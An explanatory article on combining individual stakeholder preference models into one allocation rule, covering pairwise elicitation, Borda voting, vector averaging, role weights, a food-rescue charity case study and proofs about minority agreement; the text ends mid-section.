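# Combining Individual Preference Models into One AI Decision Rule: Weighting Stakeholders by Role, and Who May Set the Weights

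## From one person's choices to a rule for everyone

A food-rescue charity collects surplus food from shops and canteens and passes it on to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Each carload, about 60 meals, goes to one organisation. Staff can choose which one case by case, or a programmer can write a formula. Since the late 2010s, researchers in computational social choice, a field that uses the tools of computer science to study voting and other group decisions, have developed another option. They train a separate model to predict how each stakeholder would choose, then combine the models into one rule. The stakeholders are the people who run the system, use it, supply it or live with its results.

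Suppose three organisations could take the carload. A food pantry is 45 minutes' drive from the donor, in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 48%. A shelter is 15 minutes away, where the rate is 18%, and an after-school programme is 27 minutes away, where it is 36%. A dispatcher on the charity's staff may well prefer the shelter, because they still have to find a volunteer to drive. The driver gives up the time, but may have volunteered in order to get food to the poorest places. Someone who works at a recipient organisation sees the need at first hand, but also knows that the food won't arrive unless someone is willing to drive it. The conflict between distance and need also arises in practice. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule of this kind built with the stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, and points out that donors are often in wealthier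 areas, so short trips tend to favour wealthier recipients.

### Learning one person's priorities

Few people can say how many minutes of driving a given difference in poverty is worth, but most can say which of two organisations should get the food. The usual method is therefore pairwise elicitation, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two hypothetical recipients described by the same short list of features. In the food-donation study, each person answered 40 to 50 random pairs in a one-hour session, on eight features that included travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The choice of features settles some of what a collective rule will value before anyone answers a question. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at the race, gender or age of the people served. That was a defensible decision, but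 it meant that no participant's model could respond to those things.

A program uses the answers to estimate a scoring vector, written θ (theta), which is a list of weights for how much each feature counts for this person. An option's score is the sum of each feature times its weight. Suppose there are only two features, poverty rate and travel time, scaled so that 60% and 60 minutes each equal 1. The pantry's features are then (0.8, 0.75). For a dispatcher with θ = (1, −2), the pantry's score is 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.7. The shelter's is 1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.2, so the model ranks the shelter higher. The table adds two more people, and all the weights are invented.

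| Organisation | Features (poverty, travel) | Dispatcher, θ = (1, −2) | Driver, θ = (5, −1) | Recipient's worker, θ = (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | (0.8, 0.75) | −0.70 | 3.25 | 0.95 |
| Shelter | (0.3, 0.25) | −0.20 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| After-school programme | (0.6, 0.45) | −0.30 | 2.55 | 1.05 |

Real answers are less tidy than this, since the same person may choose differently on two similar pairs. Random utility models allow for that by treating the value a person puts on an option as a random draw centred on the option's score. In the Thurstone-Mosteller version the draws follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, give each draw a variance of ½. The difference between two independent draws then has a variance of 1, and the chance that a person picks option x over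 option z comes out as

P(x over z) = Φ(θ · (x − z)),

where θ · (x − z) is simply the gap between the two scores and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The dispatcher's gap between shelter and pantry is 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the model expects the dispatcher to pick the shelter 69% of the time. The driver prefers the pantry by a gap of 2, which gives 98%.

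Learning runs this calculation backwards. In a Harvard lecture on social choice and AI, Procaccia (2026) describes the task as finding, for each voter separately, the vector θ that makes that voter's recorded choices most likely. This means maximising the sum of log Φ(θ · (x − z)) over all the pairs in which the voter chose x and rejected z. The sum is a concave function of θ, so it has no false peaks and standard optimisation methods work well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how many answers this takes by simulating 20 voters with ten features and checking how often the learned vectors led to the same collective winner, out of five options, as the true ones. They did so in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. The simulated voters followed the model exactly, which real people may not do.

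Doubling every number in θ changes no ranking, as Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *The End Justifies the Mean*. But it does make the person's choices less noisy, which causes trouble later. A dispatcher with θ = (2, −4) ranks the three organisations the same way as before but picks the shelter over the pantry 84% of the time instead of 69%. The vector's direction represents the person's priorities, and its length reflects how consistently the person applies them.

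Lee and colleagues assume that the score measures the person's opinion of what does most good for society, rather than the person's own gain. But a driver who picks the nearby shelter may believe that short trips keep volunteers in the service, or may want to get home, and would give the same answers in either case.

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. Several participants in the food-donation study favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a single weight on size can't capture. The researchers tried adding squared features, which fitted such preferences better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, most likely because adding them meant estimating more numbers from the same few answers. They kept the simple version, which was also the easiest to explain to the people it represented.

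Individual preference models can also be built in other ways. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes learning a voter's personal weights from the options they approved in the past, without pairwise questions, so that a model can vote in their place when they are absent. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, whose 2024 paper is the basis of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), fine-tuned six language models on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. A language model can process a proposal as text, without a list of features, but it has no short vector for its owner to inspect and correct.

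A model that predicts individual choices accurately can still misrepresent the group, because small errors about individuals can lean in the same direction and add up. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) compared models that fill in missing votes on online deliberation platforms. Models with similar accuracy on single votes differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

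### Adding up rankings

Once each model has ranked the options, a voting rule can combine the rankings. The Borda rule is the most common in this literature. Each ranking gives an option one point for every option placed below it, and the option with the most points wins. According to *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016), the rule goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda, who in 1781 objected to the French Academy of Sciences counting only first choices when it chose new members.

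With three organisations, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. The dispatcher ranks the shelter first, then the after-school programme, then the pantry, and the driver ranks them in the reverse order. The recipient's worker ranks the programme first, the pantry second and the shelter last. The programme gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the pantry 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, and the shelter 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The three would tie on first choices alone, but under Borda the programme wins, and it is the only one that nobody ranks last.

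### Pooling, averaging and voting

Baharav and colleagues distinguish three ways to turn many people's preferences into one rule: voting, pooling everyone's answers to fit a single model, and combining the individual models directly, most often by averaging their scoring vectors.

Pooling needs no individual models. It is the standard method for training language models on human ratings, and *Representative Social Choice* (2024) describes that training as an attempt to represent a whole population through a sample of people and questions. It is also the crudest of the three methods, because the single model does not distinguish disagreement between people from hesitation within one person. Suppose the dispatcher, the driver and the recipient's worker each compared the pantry with the shelter many times. They would choose the pantry in about 31%, 98% and 69% of their answers, which is 66%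 of the pool if each answered equally often. Three people who each chose the pantry 66% of the time would give the same figure. Pooling also gives more weight to people who answer more questions, so if the driver answered three times as many as anyone else, the driver would count three times as much.

With averaging, each person has a separate preference vector until the last step, when the vectors are combined. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this method for speed, since their test case was a self-driving car that had a split second to act on the opinions of 1.3 million people. They average all the vectors in advance and use the result as one fixed rule. In simulations with five options, the rule's top choice matched the winner of a Borda vote up to 93.9% of the time, and agreement rose with the number of voters. A fixed vector is also easy to publish and check, because anyone can see what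 it gives weight to.

The three stakeholders show how averaging can go wrong. Their vectors add up to (10, −6), and dividing by three would not change the ranking. With this sum, the pantry scores 3.5, the after-school programme 3.3 and the shelter 1.5, so the pantry wins, whereas the Borda vote chose the programme. The driver's vector, (5, −1), is more than twice as long as the dispatcher's, (1, −2), and the extra length pulls the average towards the driver's opinion. If all three vectors are scaled to the same length before averaging, as Baharav and colleagues do, the programme wins here too, although no stakeholder's ranking has changed. If length mainly reflects how consistently people answered a questionnaire, it seems a poor reason to give them a larger say, and the unscaled average looks like a mistake. Someone who takes a long vector as a sign of conviction may disagree.

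Letting the models vote avoids the problem, because a ranking has no length. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach, called virtual democracy, as learning models of individual people's preferences and aggregating the predictions each time a decision comes up. The individual models stay in use, so the charity can see how each group ranked the organisation that won. However, voting ignores the size of the gaps between options. The recipient's worker puts the programme barely ahead of the pantry, 1.05 to 0.95, yet this moves as many points as the driver's much stronger preference for the pantry.

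The result of a Borda vote can also depend on options that have no chance of winning. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted rankings of five options: x, u, v, y, w and y, w, x, u, v. Option x beats y by 6 points to 5. Without u and v, y wins by 3 points to 2, though neither voter has changed their mind. For a food charity, u and v might be two pantries that close on Fridays. With a fixed scoring vector, removing losing options can't change the winner, because each option's score depends only on its own features.

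Baharav and colleagues rank the methods by how much information they use about individuals, with pooling at the bottom, voting in the middle and direct combination of the models at the top. A plain average uses the richest information but compresses it into a single vector, which may barely reflect a minority's opinion. Proportionality addresses this by requiring that a group with a given share of the weight agree with at least that share of the pairwise rankings.

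### Weights, and the right to set them

So far everyone has counted equally. A role weight gives a group a set share of the voting power based on what the group does. For example, staff might hold half, and drivers and recipients a quarter each. In the Borda vote above, these weights double the dispatcher's points. The programme then has 5 points, the shelter 4 and the pantry 3, so the programme still wins. The shelter, the dispatcher's favourite, ties with the programme only when staff hold three fifths of the weight.

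Such weights affect representativeness, which is how well the people modelled and their weights reflect everyone the system affects. A system can be unrepresentative before any weighting starts if some of those affected are not modelled. Lee and colleagues did not model the people who eat the donated food, explaining that these people rarely know where it comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Changing the weights among donors, drivers, staff and recipient organisations cannot add the preferences of people who were not modelled.

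A rule may represent everyone faithfully and still lack accountability, which exists when an identifiable party must explain a decision and can face correction or sanction for it. If the pantry asks why it got nothing this month, the dispatcher can attribute the decision to the vote, and each voter to the other voters.

People also ask whether such a rule is legitimate, a word with two easily confused senses. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to decide for others. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if those others accept that it has this right. Lee and colleagues include both senses in one footnote, which takes from the sociologist Max Weber the idea that authority is given prestige, and from the political theorist Archon Fung the idea that people have good reason to support a legitimate policy. Interviews can establish that participants accept a rule,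 but not that they should accept it or that people who weren't interviewed would.

Whoever builds a collective rule therefore has to choose the aggregation rule and the weights together, because a promise to count staff double can change who gets the food under one rule but not under another. Doubling the dispatcher's weight left the winner of the Borda vote unchanged. In the unscaled average, doubling it makes the vectors add up to (11, −8), which puts the after-school programme ahead of the pantry, 3.0 to 2.8.

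## A field study: a food charity's stakeholders build its allocation rule

On a busy day, each dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue had to place more than 100 donations. After the dispatcher picked a recipient organisation, the charity posted the trip on an app for a volunteer driver to claim. Dispatchers often picked organisations that were convenient or that came to mind because they had recently sent food there, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would reduce the work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against driving distance and were open to letting other people help decide.

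Lee and colleagues worked on the allocation rule with the charity's stakeholders for a year. They used the Borda voting rule to combine the participants' models because it is simple and because Kahng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had found that it works well even when the models contain errors.

### Who took part

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers recruited people who replied, aiming for five to eight in each group. They recruited eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six donors this way. A couple who answered together and shared a model counted as one of the drivers. All three staff members who oversaw the matching of donations also took part, bringing the total to 23 participants. The study identifies participants by a letter and number, with F for staff, R for recipient organisations, V for volunteers and D for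 donors.

All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues attributed this to relying on volunteers in a city where most charity staff and volunteers are white, and they planned to recruit more people from minorities in the next round. Of the 16 participants who filled in an optional survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

Clients, the study's term for the people who eat the food, had no models of their own. Staff of recipient organisations spoke for them, and some were odd stand-ins. One of the eight staff members worked at an animal shelter. Five of the other seven served neighbourhoods with poverty rates below 23%, the average the researchers give for client neighbourhoods. These staff may still understand hardship well, but nobody asked clients the same questions to check. The team had interviewed clients for an earlier study, so it could evidently have reached a few.

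Fifteen participants completed every session. The other eight, four of them donors, dropped out after the first one or two because their jobs or schedules had changed, but their models stayed in the final rule. So four of the six models representing donors belonged to people who never got to see how well the model predicted their choices or to reject it for another.

### Two models for each person

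The first session produced the learned model described above. In the second, participants wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each feature of an organisation. A high poverty rate might earn 30 points, for example, and a long drive none. The organisation with the most points would get the food. Participants tried the rule on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Writing a rule changed some people's minds, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 pairwise comparisons to retrain their learned model.

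For the third session, everyone answered the same 50 new pairs, which the researchers used to test each participant's two models. They showed each participant graphs of the two models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every pair where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. They then asked which model represented the participant better. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written. Either kind of model could be used in the vote, since both rank all the organisations.

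The table gives the share of the 50 answers that each model predicted correctly. F1 chose the learned model but didn't answer the test questions.

| Participant | Learned model | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 92% | 68% |
| F3 | 92% | 86% |
| R1 | 90% | 80% |
| R2 | 90% | 76% |
| R3 | 78% | 70% |
| R5 | 94% | 92% |
| R7 | 74% | 74% |
| V1 | 90% | 76% |
| V3 | 92% | 82% |
| V4 | 78% | 82% |
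| V5 | 56% | 80% |
| V6 | 68% | 88% |
| D2 | 86% | 68% |
| D4 | 78% | 68% |

The learned models average 83% and the hand-written rules 78% (arithmetic from the table). The learned model did better for ten people, worse for three and equally well for one. But fifty questions is a small test. A model that is right 80% of the time will usually score between about 69% and 91% on a set that size, so a gap like R5's could easily be due to chance. Many participants had also retrained the learned model last, which gave it the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking.

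V5's learned model was barely better than chance. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy tended to be low for people who said they had applied their own rules inconsistently. In such cases, part of the error may come from the answers themselves, and a better algorithm would not remove that part.

The models may also perform worse in real use, because the test pairs were random and many probably compared a clearly suitable organisation with a clearly unsuitable one. The leading candidates for an actual donation are more alike, and under the formula given earlier, a model's prediction approaches 50% as the gap between two scores shrinks. But a mistake between two nearly equal candidates matters less to the person whose model made it, so the damage may be modest.

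Not every participant wanted the model that best predicted their answers. R2 chose his hand-written rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over the learned model, which matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he trusted the rule he had reasoned out more than his case-by-case choices, so he took the mismatches as evidence against those choices.

F3, a member of staff, had the opposite reaction to a similar conflict. When she compared pairs of organisations, she thought of her daily work and put travel time first. When she wrote a rule, she favoured income and poverty. She said the written rule appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the model learned from her comparisons because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Both models reflected her views, and which one counts as her preference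 depends partly on how the researchers asked. The allocation rule gave each staff member about 15% of the vote, as the next step shows, so her choice between the two models had more effect than anything most other participants did.

### From 23 models to 100 votes

Partway through the project, five participants representing all four groups met for a workshop. The researchers explained the Borda rule, taking care not to call it "democratic" or "equal", and asked whether everyone's opinion should count the same. They asked later participants this question in the final interviews. All but one said that a group's weight should depend on its role.

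Each participant proposed a division of the voting power, and the researchers averaged the proposals, which gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Of the 15 participants, 13 gave staff the largest share, reasoning that staff run the operation and know the most about all of it. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, because donors have nothing more to do with the food once it leaves their doors. The donors agreed, though only two of the six were still taking part by the final interviews. Participants gave recipient organisations and volunteers similar shares, noting that recipients have to be willing to accept what arrives and that volunteer drivers meet people at both ends of the trip.

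These reasons concern knowledge and involvement, and nobody seems to have proposed weighting people by how much they stood to gain or lose. Whether the participants were the right people to set the weights is a separate question.

Lee and colleagues applied the weights by giving each group one vote for each percentage point of its weight, 100 in total, and dividing the group's votes evenly among its models. Staff had 46 votes and three models, so each staff model's ranking counted 46/3 times. The paper gives only this division, and the other figures in the last two columns were calculated from its numbers.

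| Group | Models | Group's votes | Votes per model | Group's share if every model counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 46/3 ≈ 15.33 | 13.0% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 24/8 = 3.00 | 34.8% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 19/6 ≈ 3.17 | 26.1% |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 | 26.1% |

One staff member therefore counted for about five people from recipient organisations, or more than eight donors. If F2's model moved a pantry up one place in its ranking, the pantry would gain 15.33 points. If five recipient-organisation models each moved it down one place, it would lose 15 points and still come out slightly ahead.

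Participants gave recipient organisations more total weight than volunteers, but in the table each recipient's model has slightly less weight than each volunteer's, because eight recipients signed up and only six volunteers did. If two recipients had not replied to the email, the other six would have had four votes each. Fixed group weights protect a group from being outnumbered, but they also make each member's say depend on how many others in the group take part.

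If every model had counted equally, staff would have had 13% of the vote. The weights raised their share to 46% and reduced every other group's. Donors' share fell the most in proportion, from 26% to 11%. The share of recipient organisations, the clients' only representatives, fell from 35% to 24%.

### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues then ran the weighted vote on the charity's records for March to August 2018. These covered 1,760 donations from 169 donors, with 380 organisations eligible to receive them. For each donation, the program removed any organisation that didn't take that type of food or would not be open for at least two hours before 6 p.m., and the 23 models ranked the rest. The researchers compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions and with a program that picked recipients at random.

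| Measure | Dispatchers | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one gets them all. Random choice scored 32, which is close to the lowest score possible here. With fewer than five donations per organisation, luck alone leaves some with two and others with eight, and opening hours add to the unevenness. The vote scored 42, much closer to random choice than to the dispatchers' 68. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about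 5% of the total under the dispatchers and about 20% under the vote.

Few methods would spread food more evenly than random choice, but random choice takes no account of need. In effect, the dispatchers didn't either. The poverty rates of the neighbourhoods they sent food to closely followed those of the recipients as a whole, much as if they had chosen at random. The vote sent noticeably more food to neighbourhoods where about half the people were poor. The change in the median poverty rate, 3.3 percentage points, is small by comparison.

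Most surprisingly, the median trip became about 11% shorter, although the charity had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives. A likely explanation is that the dispatchers had been calling the organisations they remembered, some of which were far away, rather than carefully weighing fairness against distance. The program could check every open organisation in about five seconds. When people's decisions fall well short of the best available compromise, a program can improve on both aims at once.

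That explanation also limits what the simulation can show about voting. Two of the eight features were how many weeks ago an organisation last received food and how many donations it had received in the past three months. Any rule that favours organisations that have waited longer will move frequent recipients down the list and spread the food more evenly. A sensible formula written by one programmer using the same features might have produced similar results. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a formula, so the gains over the dispatchers can't be credited to participation.

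They can't be credited to the role weights either, because the study reports no run in which every model, or every group, had the same weight. Such a run would have been easy, since only the multipliers had to change. Without it, the effect of giving staff 46% remains a guess. It may have been small, because the groups had a lot in common. Each group's average model had distance among its top three features and favoured organisations in greater need. When Baharav and colleagues re-analysed the study's data, they too found the participants' scoring vectors fairly alike. But staff gave travel time and the last donation much more weight than the other features, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. If the role weights had any effect, they probably shortened the drives and sped up the rotation, somewhat to the disadvantage of the poorest neighbourhoods.

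The replay is also easier for the program than a working day would be. Dispatchers in 2018 had to deal with pantries that didn't answer the phone or had no room left in the fridge, and the two filters cover neither problem. A driver also has to accept each trip, and the records don't show whether anyone would have taken the trips that the vote proposed. The researchers say that they applied only some of the constraints the dispatchers faced.

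### What the participants thought of it

In the interviews, all participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its decision to involve several groups had made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Eight felt more sympathy for the charity's staff. D2 and V3, for instance, were grateful to the dispatchers after trying to choose between a dozen very similar organisations themselves. Eight were also reassured to find that other groups shared their broad priorities.

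These answers are hard to interpret. The researchers asking the questions had built the system and had spent several sessions with each participant. D2 said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, which is a sound reason for him but doesn't help someone who uses the software without knowing them. Three participants couldn't think of any other way to combine the models, and R2 said he was fine with the Borda rule partly for that reason. The study had no comparison group that received an equally patient explanation of an ordinary formula.

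V6, a volunteer in her twenties, reacted differently. She cared most about food access, income and poverty, and saw that the average staff model gave them little weight. She still called the algorithm fair, since everyone had built it together, but she trusted the charity less because she concluded that its staff believed in different principles. She had put a lot of work into her own model and wondered whether others had been as careful.

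The difference with staff that troubled V6 had more effect than one with any other group would have, since staff held 46 of the 100 votes and her own model held about three. The study doesn't report that she objected to the weights. Her case shows that a person can have good reasons both to accept a procedure and to lose confidence in the people who run it. She would have counted as satisfied in a survey that covered only whether the algorithm was fair. V6 would presumably have trusted the charity as much as before if the researchers had kept the group models private, as their method allows, so a charity might not welcome this openness.

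V6 liked that a person would make the final decision, and nearly everyone agreed with her. The software the participants tried only gave a dispatcher a list of the twelve highest-scoring organisations, with each one's Borda score and average rank from each stakeholder group. F3 thought this arrangement combined the software's data with details a computer would never have, such as which organisation loves peaches and bakes them into pies. R2 hoped the list would leave dispatchers less room for favouritism.

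The list often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those as well. This is how Borda tends to work with hundreds of options. An organisation that all the models rank fairly high can collect more points than one that a single group ranks first and the others rank in the middle. The staff's favourite could therefore miss the list of twelve even though staff had 46% of the votes.

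The staff had another kind of power, however, because the dispatchers who chose from the list were staff too. F3 said that she wouldn't base a decision on the other groups' rankings alone but might use them to break a tie between two similar organisations. V6 hoped for more than tie-breaking and wanted staff who saw the difference on their screens to reconsider. Each group's say in practice would have depended on the final choice as well as the 46 votes, and the study has no data on how dispatchers would have made that choice.

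Some of the clearest benefits came from the individual models before any vote took place, so a charity could get them without combining the models. The volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time, although the staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. F2 began to wonder whether she had been listening mainly to the people who complained. The staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations, which none of them had noticed while making decisions alone.

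### What the charity went on to use

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next, with more participants, including clients, and a way for people to join later or update their models. No published account shows that this happened. *The Right to AI* (2025), a paper that reviews nine participatory AI projects, lists this one's outcome as prototype algorithms.

The dispatchers did get a related tool. The charity works with a software platform called Food Rescue Hero, which other food-rescue organisations also use. According to Food Rescue Hero, the platform introduced a feature called Suggested Nonprofits in 2024, which gives dispatchers a ranked list of organisations to call. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the feature to research with Jonathan Lynn and Min Kyung Lee, the first author of the 2019 study. The research identified which facts about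 a donation and an organisation matter most in choosing a recipient.

The feature first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food. The rest rank higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while, and a dispatcher then decides whom to call. The platform's description includes no models of individual stakeholders, no vote and no role weights. What the researchers learned from the participants may have influenced the choice of factors, but someone at the platform appears to have set the ranking for everybody.

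The new ranking uses no outside data on poverty or food insecurity, although all the participants had given priority to poorer neighbourhoods. Food Rescue Hero explains that the figures are patchy across the areas where its partners work, so using them would help some partners and not others. It hopes to add them if national standards emerge. For now the list depends on distance and the time since the last donation, the two features that the staff's models had weighted most heavily in 2019. The gaps in the data are enough to explain this choice of features. Still, a tool that ranks by whatever is already in the database will tend to reflect the priorities of the people who maintain it.

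Hannah Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, writes that organisations in the lowest quarter by number of donations have doubled their count since the feature appeared. An increase is plausible, and a lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue says the feature has helped the team spread donations to newer and underserved organisations. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because an organisation that received one donation in a bad period will often get two in the next regardless of the software, and Ridge gives no figures for similar organisations without the feature. She is also firm that dispatchers should make the decisions. They know that a shelter is full because of the rain or that a manager collects her daughter at half past two on Tuesdays, she writes, and the software exists to support that knowledge.

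Two other research systems built with 412 Food Rescue deal with its volunteers, and neither chooses who gets the food. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* is about the uncertainty of relying on volunteers to collect and deliver food. In *RescueLens*, Raman, Tang and colleagues describe a language-model tool that has sorted drivers' feedback at the charity since May 2025. It identifies the donors and recipients that cause the most trouble. One organiser says that 800 recipients and 500 donors are too many to keep up with.

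Alexandros Psomas, one of the researchers on the 2019 study, later helped build a very different allocation system for another charity. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes software for a programme in Indiana that redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks. One employee had been matching loads to food banks by hand, and there too a few recipients got most of the food. The new rule compares the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point with the one nearest to the destination, and offers the load to whichever has so far received less food per person it serves. The researchers proved that this never sends a driver more than three times as far as the shortest route that includes a food bank, and in simulations for Indiana the average detour was 12%.

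The researchers chose that rule for its mathematical guarantees and because it is easy to describe and program. No stakeholder voted on it, and the software does not learn anyone's preferences. The rule went into use in April 2024 and matches loads to food banks without a dispatcher, although a food bank can refuse a load. After five refusals, a person takes over the case.

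## Mathematical results on combining models

The researchers behind the Indiana software could prove how far a driver might have to travel under their rule. Others have proved results about rules built from individual preference models, mainly about how often such a rule's decisions match each group's preferences and how much errors in the models affect those decisions.

### Averaging the scoring vectors

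The simplest rule is a weighted average. If person i has the scoring vector θᵢ and a share αᵢ of the total weight, the collective vector is

θ* = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ,

and the option with the highest score θ* · x wins. Noothigattu and colleagues, who gave everyone the same share, proved that the average is a good summary in one respect. For any option, no other single vector produces a distribution of values closer to the average of everybody's, by a standard measure called KL divergence.

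Averaging also makes the choice of voting rule unimportant. Noothigattu and colleagues considered a crowd of voters who all draw their rankings at random from the same averaged model. They showed that the option with the highest score wins, or ties for first, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never harms an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Borda and most other well-known voting rules meet these conditions.

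A fixed vector probably appeals to a charity mainly because people can read it. A pantry's director could look up how many points poverty adds and travel time subtracts, work out the pantry's score and compare it with a neighbouring pantry's. If neither organisation's features changed, the two would rank in the same order next month.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how often an averaged rule agrees with a minority. They assume two groups, with identical vectors for everyone in a group. All the vectors have the same length, so nobody gains weight from a longer one. They measure agreement between two vectors as the chance that both put a random pair of options in the same order.

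That chance depends only on the angle between the vectors. Vectors θ and ψ order options x and z the same way when θ · (x − z) and ψ · (x − z) are both positive or both negative. Picture the difference x − z as an arrow from the centre of a circle. Arrows in one half of the circle put x ahead under θ, and arrows in another half put x ahead under ψ. The vectors disagree in two wedges, each as wide as the angle between them. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, then

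agreement = (π − angle) / π,

where the angle is in radians and π radians are 180 degrees. Identical vectors agree on every pair, vectors at right angles on half of them, and opposite vectors on none.

The table applies this formula to a minority with 30% of the weight. A pair is in dispute if the two groups order it differently.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputed pairs the minority wins |
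|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30%, and it does worst when it disagrees most.

The last row can be checked by hand. Suppose 70% of a charity's stakeholders care only about sending food to large organisations, and 30% care only about sending it to small ones. If the two features are size and weeks since the last donation, the two groups' vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (0.4, 0), which points in the same direction as the majority's vector and so ranks every pair as the majority does. Including the minority only shortens the vector, which changes no ranking. Baharav and colleagues, who credit Feffer and colleagues with finding the problem, use an example like this to prove that averaging can produce a rule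 that never agrees with a group, whatever options come up.

The same calculation would be fair if the stakeholders were dividing a budget instead of producing a ranking, which has no amounts to divide. If 70% wanted to spend everything on fridges and 30% everything on vans, the average would give vans 30% of the money.

A majority can make matters worse for the minority by exaggerating its preferences. Suppose 70% of people care only about short trips, (1, 0), and 30% care only about need, (0, 1). If both groups report honestly, averaging their vectors lets the minority win 26% of the disputed pairs. But if the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), as though it objected to need, the average is (0.63, 0), which produces the majority's true ranking. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority can always do this. Whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its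 report, the majority wins every disputed pair. For a 30% minority, no stable outcome exists once the groups' vectors are about 155° apart.

These results assume that people report their vectors directly and know roughly what everyone else will report. Someone answering questions about 50 pairs of invented organisations would find it harder to manipulate the outcome, and a food charity's stakeholders may not want to try.

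Feffer and colleagues also consider two replacements for the average. The first takes the median of everyone's weights for each feature. This removes the incentive to lie, but in their two-group setting the majority wins every disputed pair even when everybody is honest. The second picks one person at random and follows that person's vector. A 30% minority then gets its way in 30% of disputed cases on average, and nobody gains by lying. Critics of such lotteries complain that they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person chosen. That complaint is serious for a single momentous decision. Chance matters less for a charity that places 100 donations a day, since luck will mostly even out, but a dispatcher might struggle to tell a pantry that it lost a donation because the computer happened to pick a donor's vector.

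### Voting with imperfect models

Virtual democracy does not use an averaged vector, but its models mispredict some rankings. Kahng and colleagues therefore looked for a voting rule whose result on the predicted rankings would usually match its result on people's true rankings. Kahng's doctoral thesis, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (2021), gives the fullest account of their argument.

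Kahng and colleagues assume that prediction errors follow the Mallows model. Each person has a true ranking, and the chance of predicting a different one is multiplied by a factor φ (phi) for every pair it puts in the wrong order. When φ is close to 0 there are almost no errors, and when it is 1 every ranking is equally likely. At φ = 0.5, the prediction correctly orders two neighbours in the true ranking two times out of three, but it correctly orders first and tenth place 99% of the time. They argue that the Mallows model suits virtual democracy unusually well, because it counts errors in pairs and the preference models learn from pairwise comparisons.

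Suppose 100 people rank ten organisations. Sixty put the pantry first and the shelter second, while forty put the shelter first and the pantry last. A rule based on pairwise majorities ranks the pantry above the shelter, by 60 votes to 40. If models of these people with φ = 0.5 vote instead, about a third of the sixty models swap the pantry and the shelter, which are adjacent in their rankings. The other forty hardly ever swap first and last place, so the shelter is expected to win by about 60 votes to 40.

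Under Borda, the true rankings give the shelter an average of 8.4 points per person and the pantry 5.4. The models' rankings give averages of about 7.6 and 5.2, so the shelter stays ahead. When a model swaps two adjacent options in a ranking, one gains a single Borda point and the other loses one, whereas in a majority count between them the swap moves a whole vote from one to the other.

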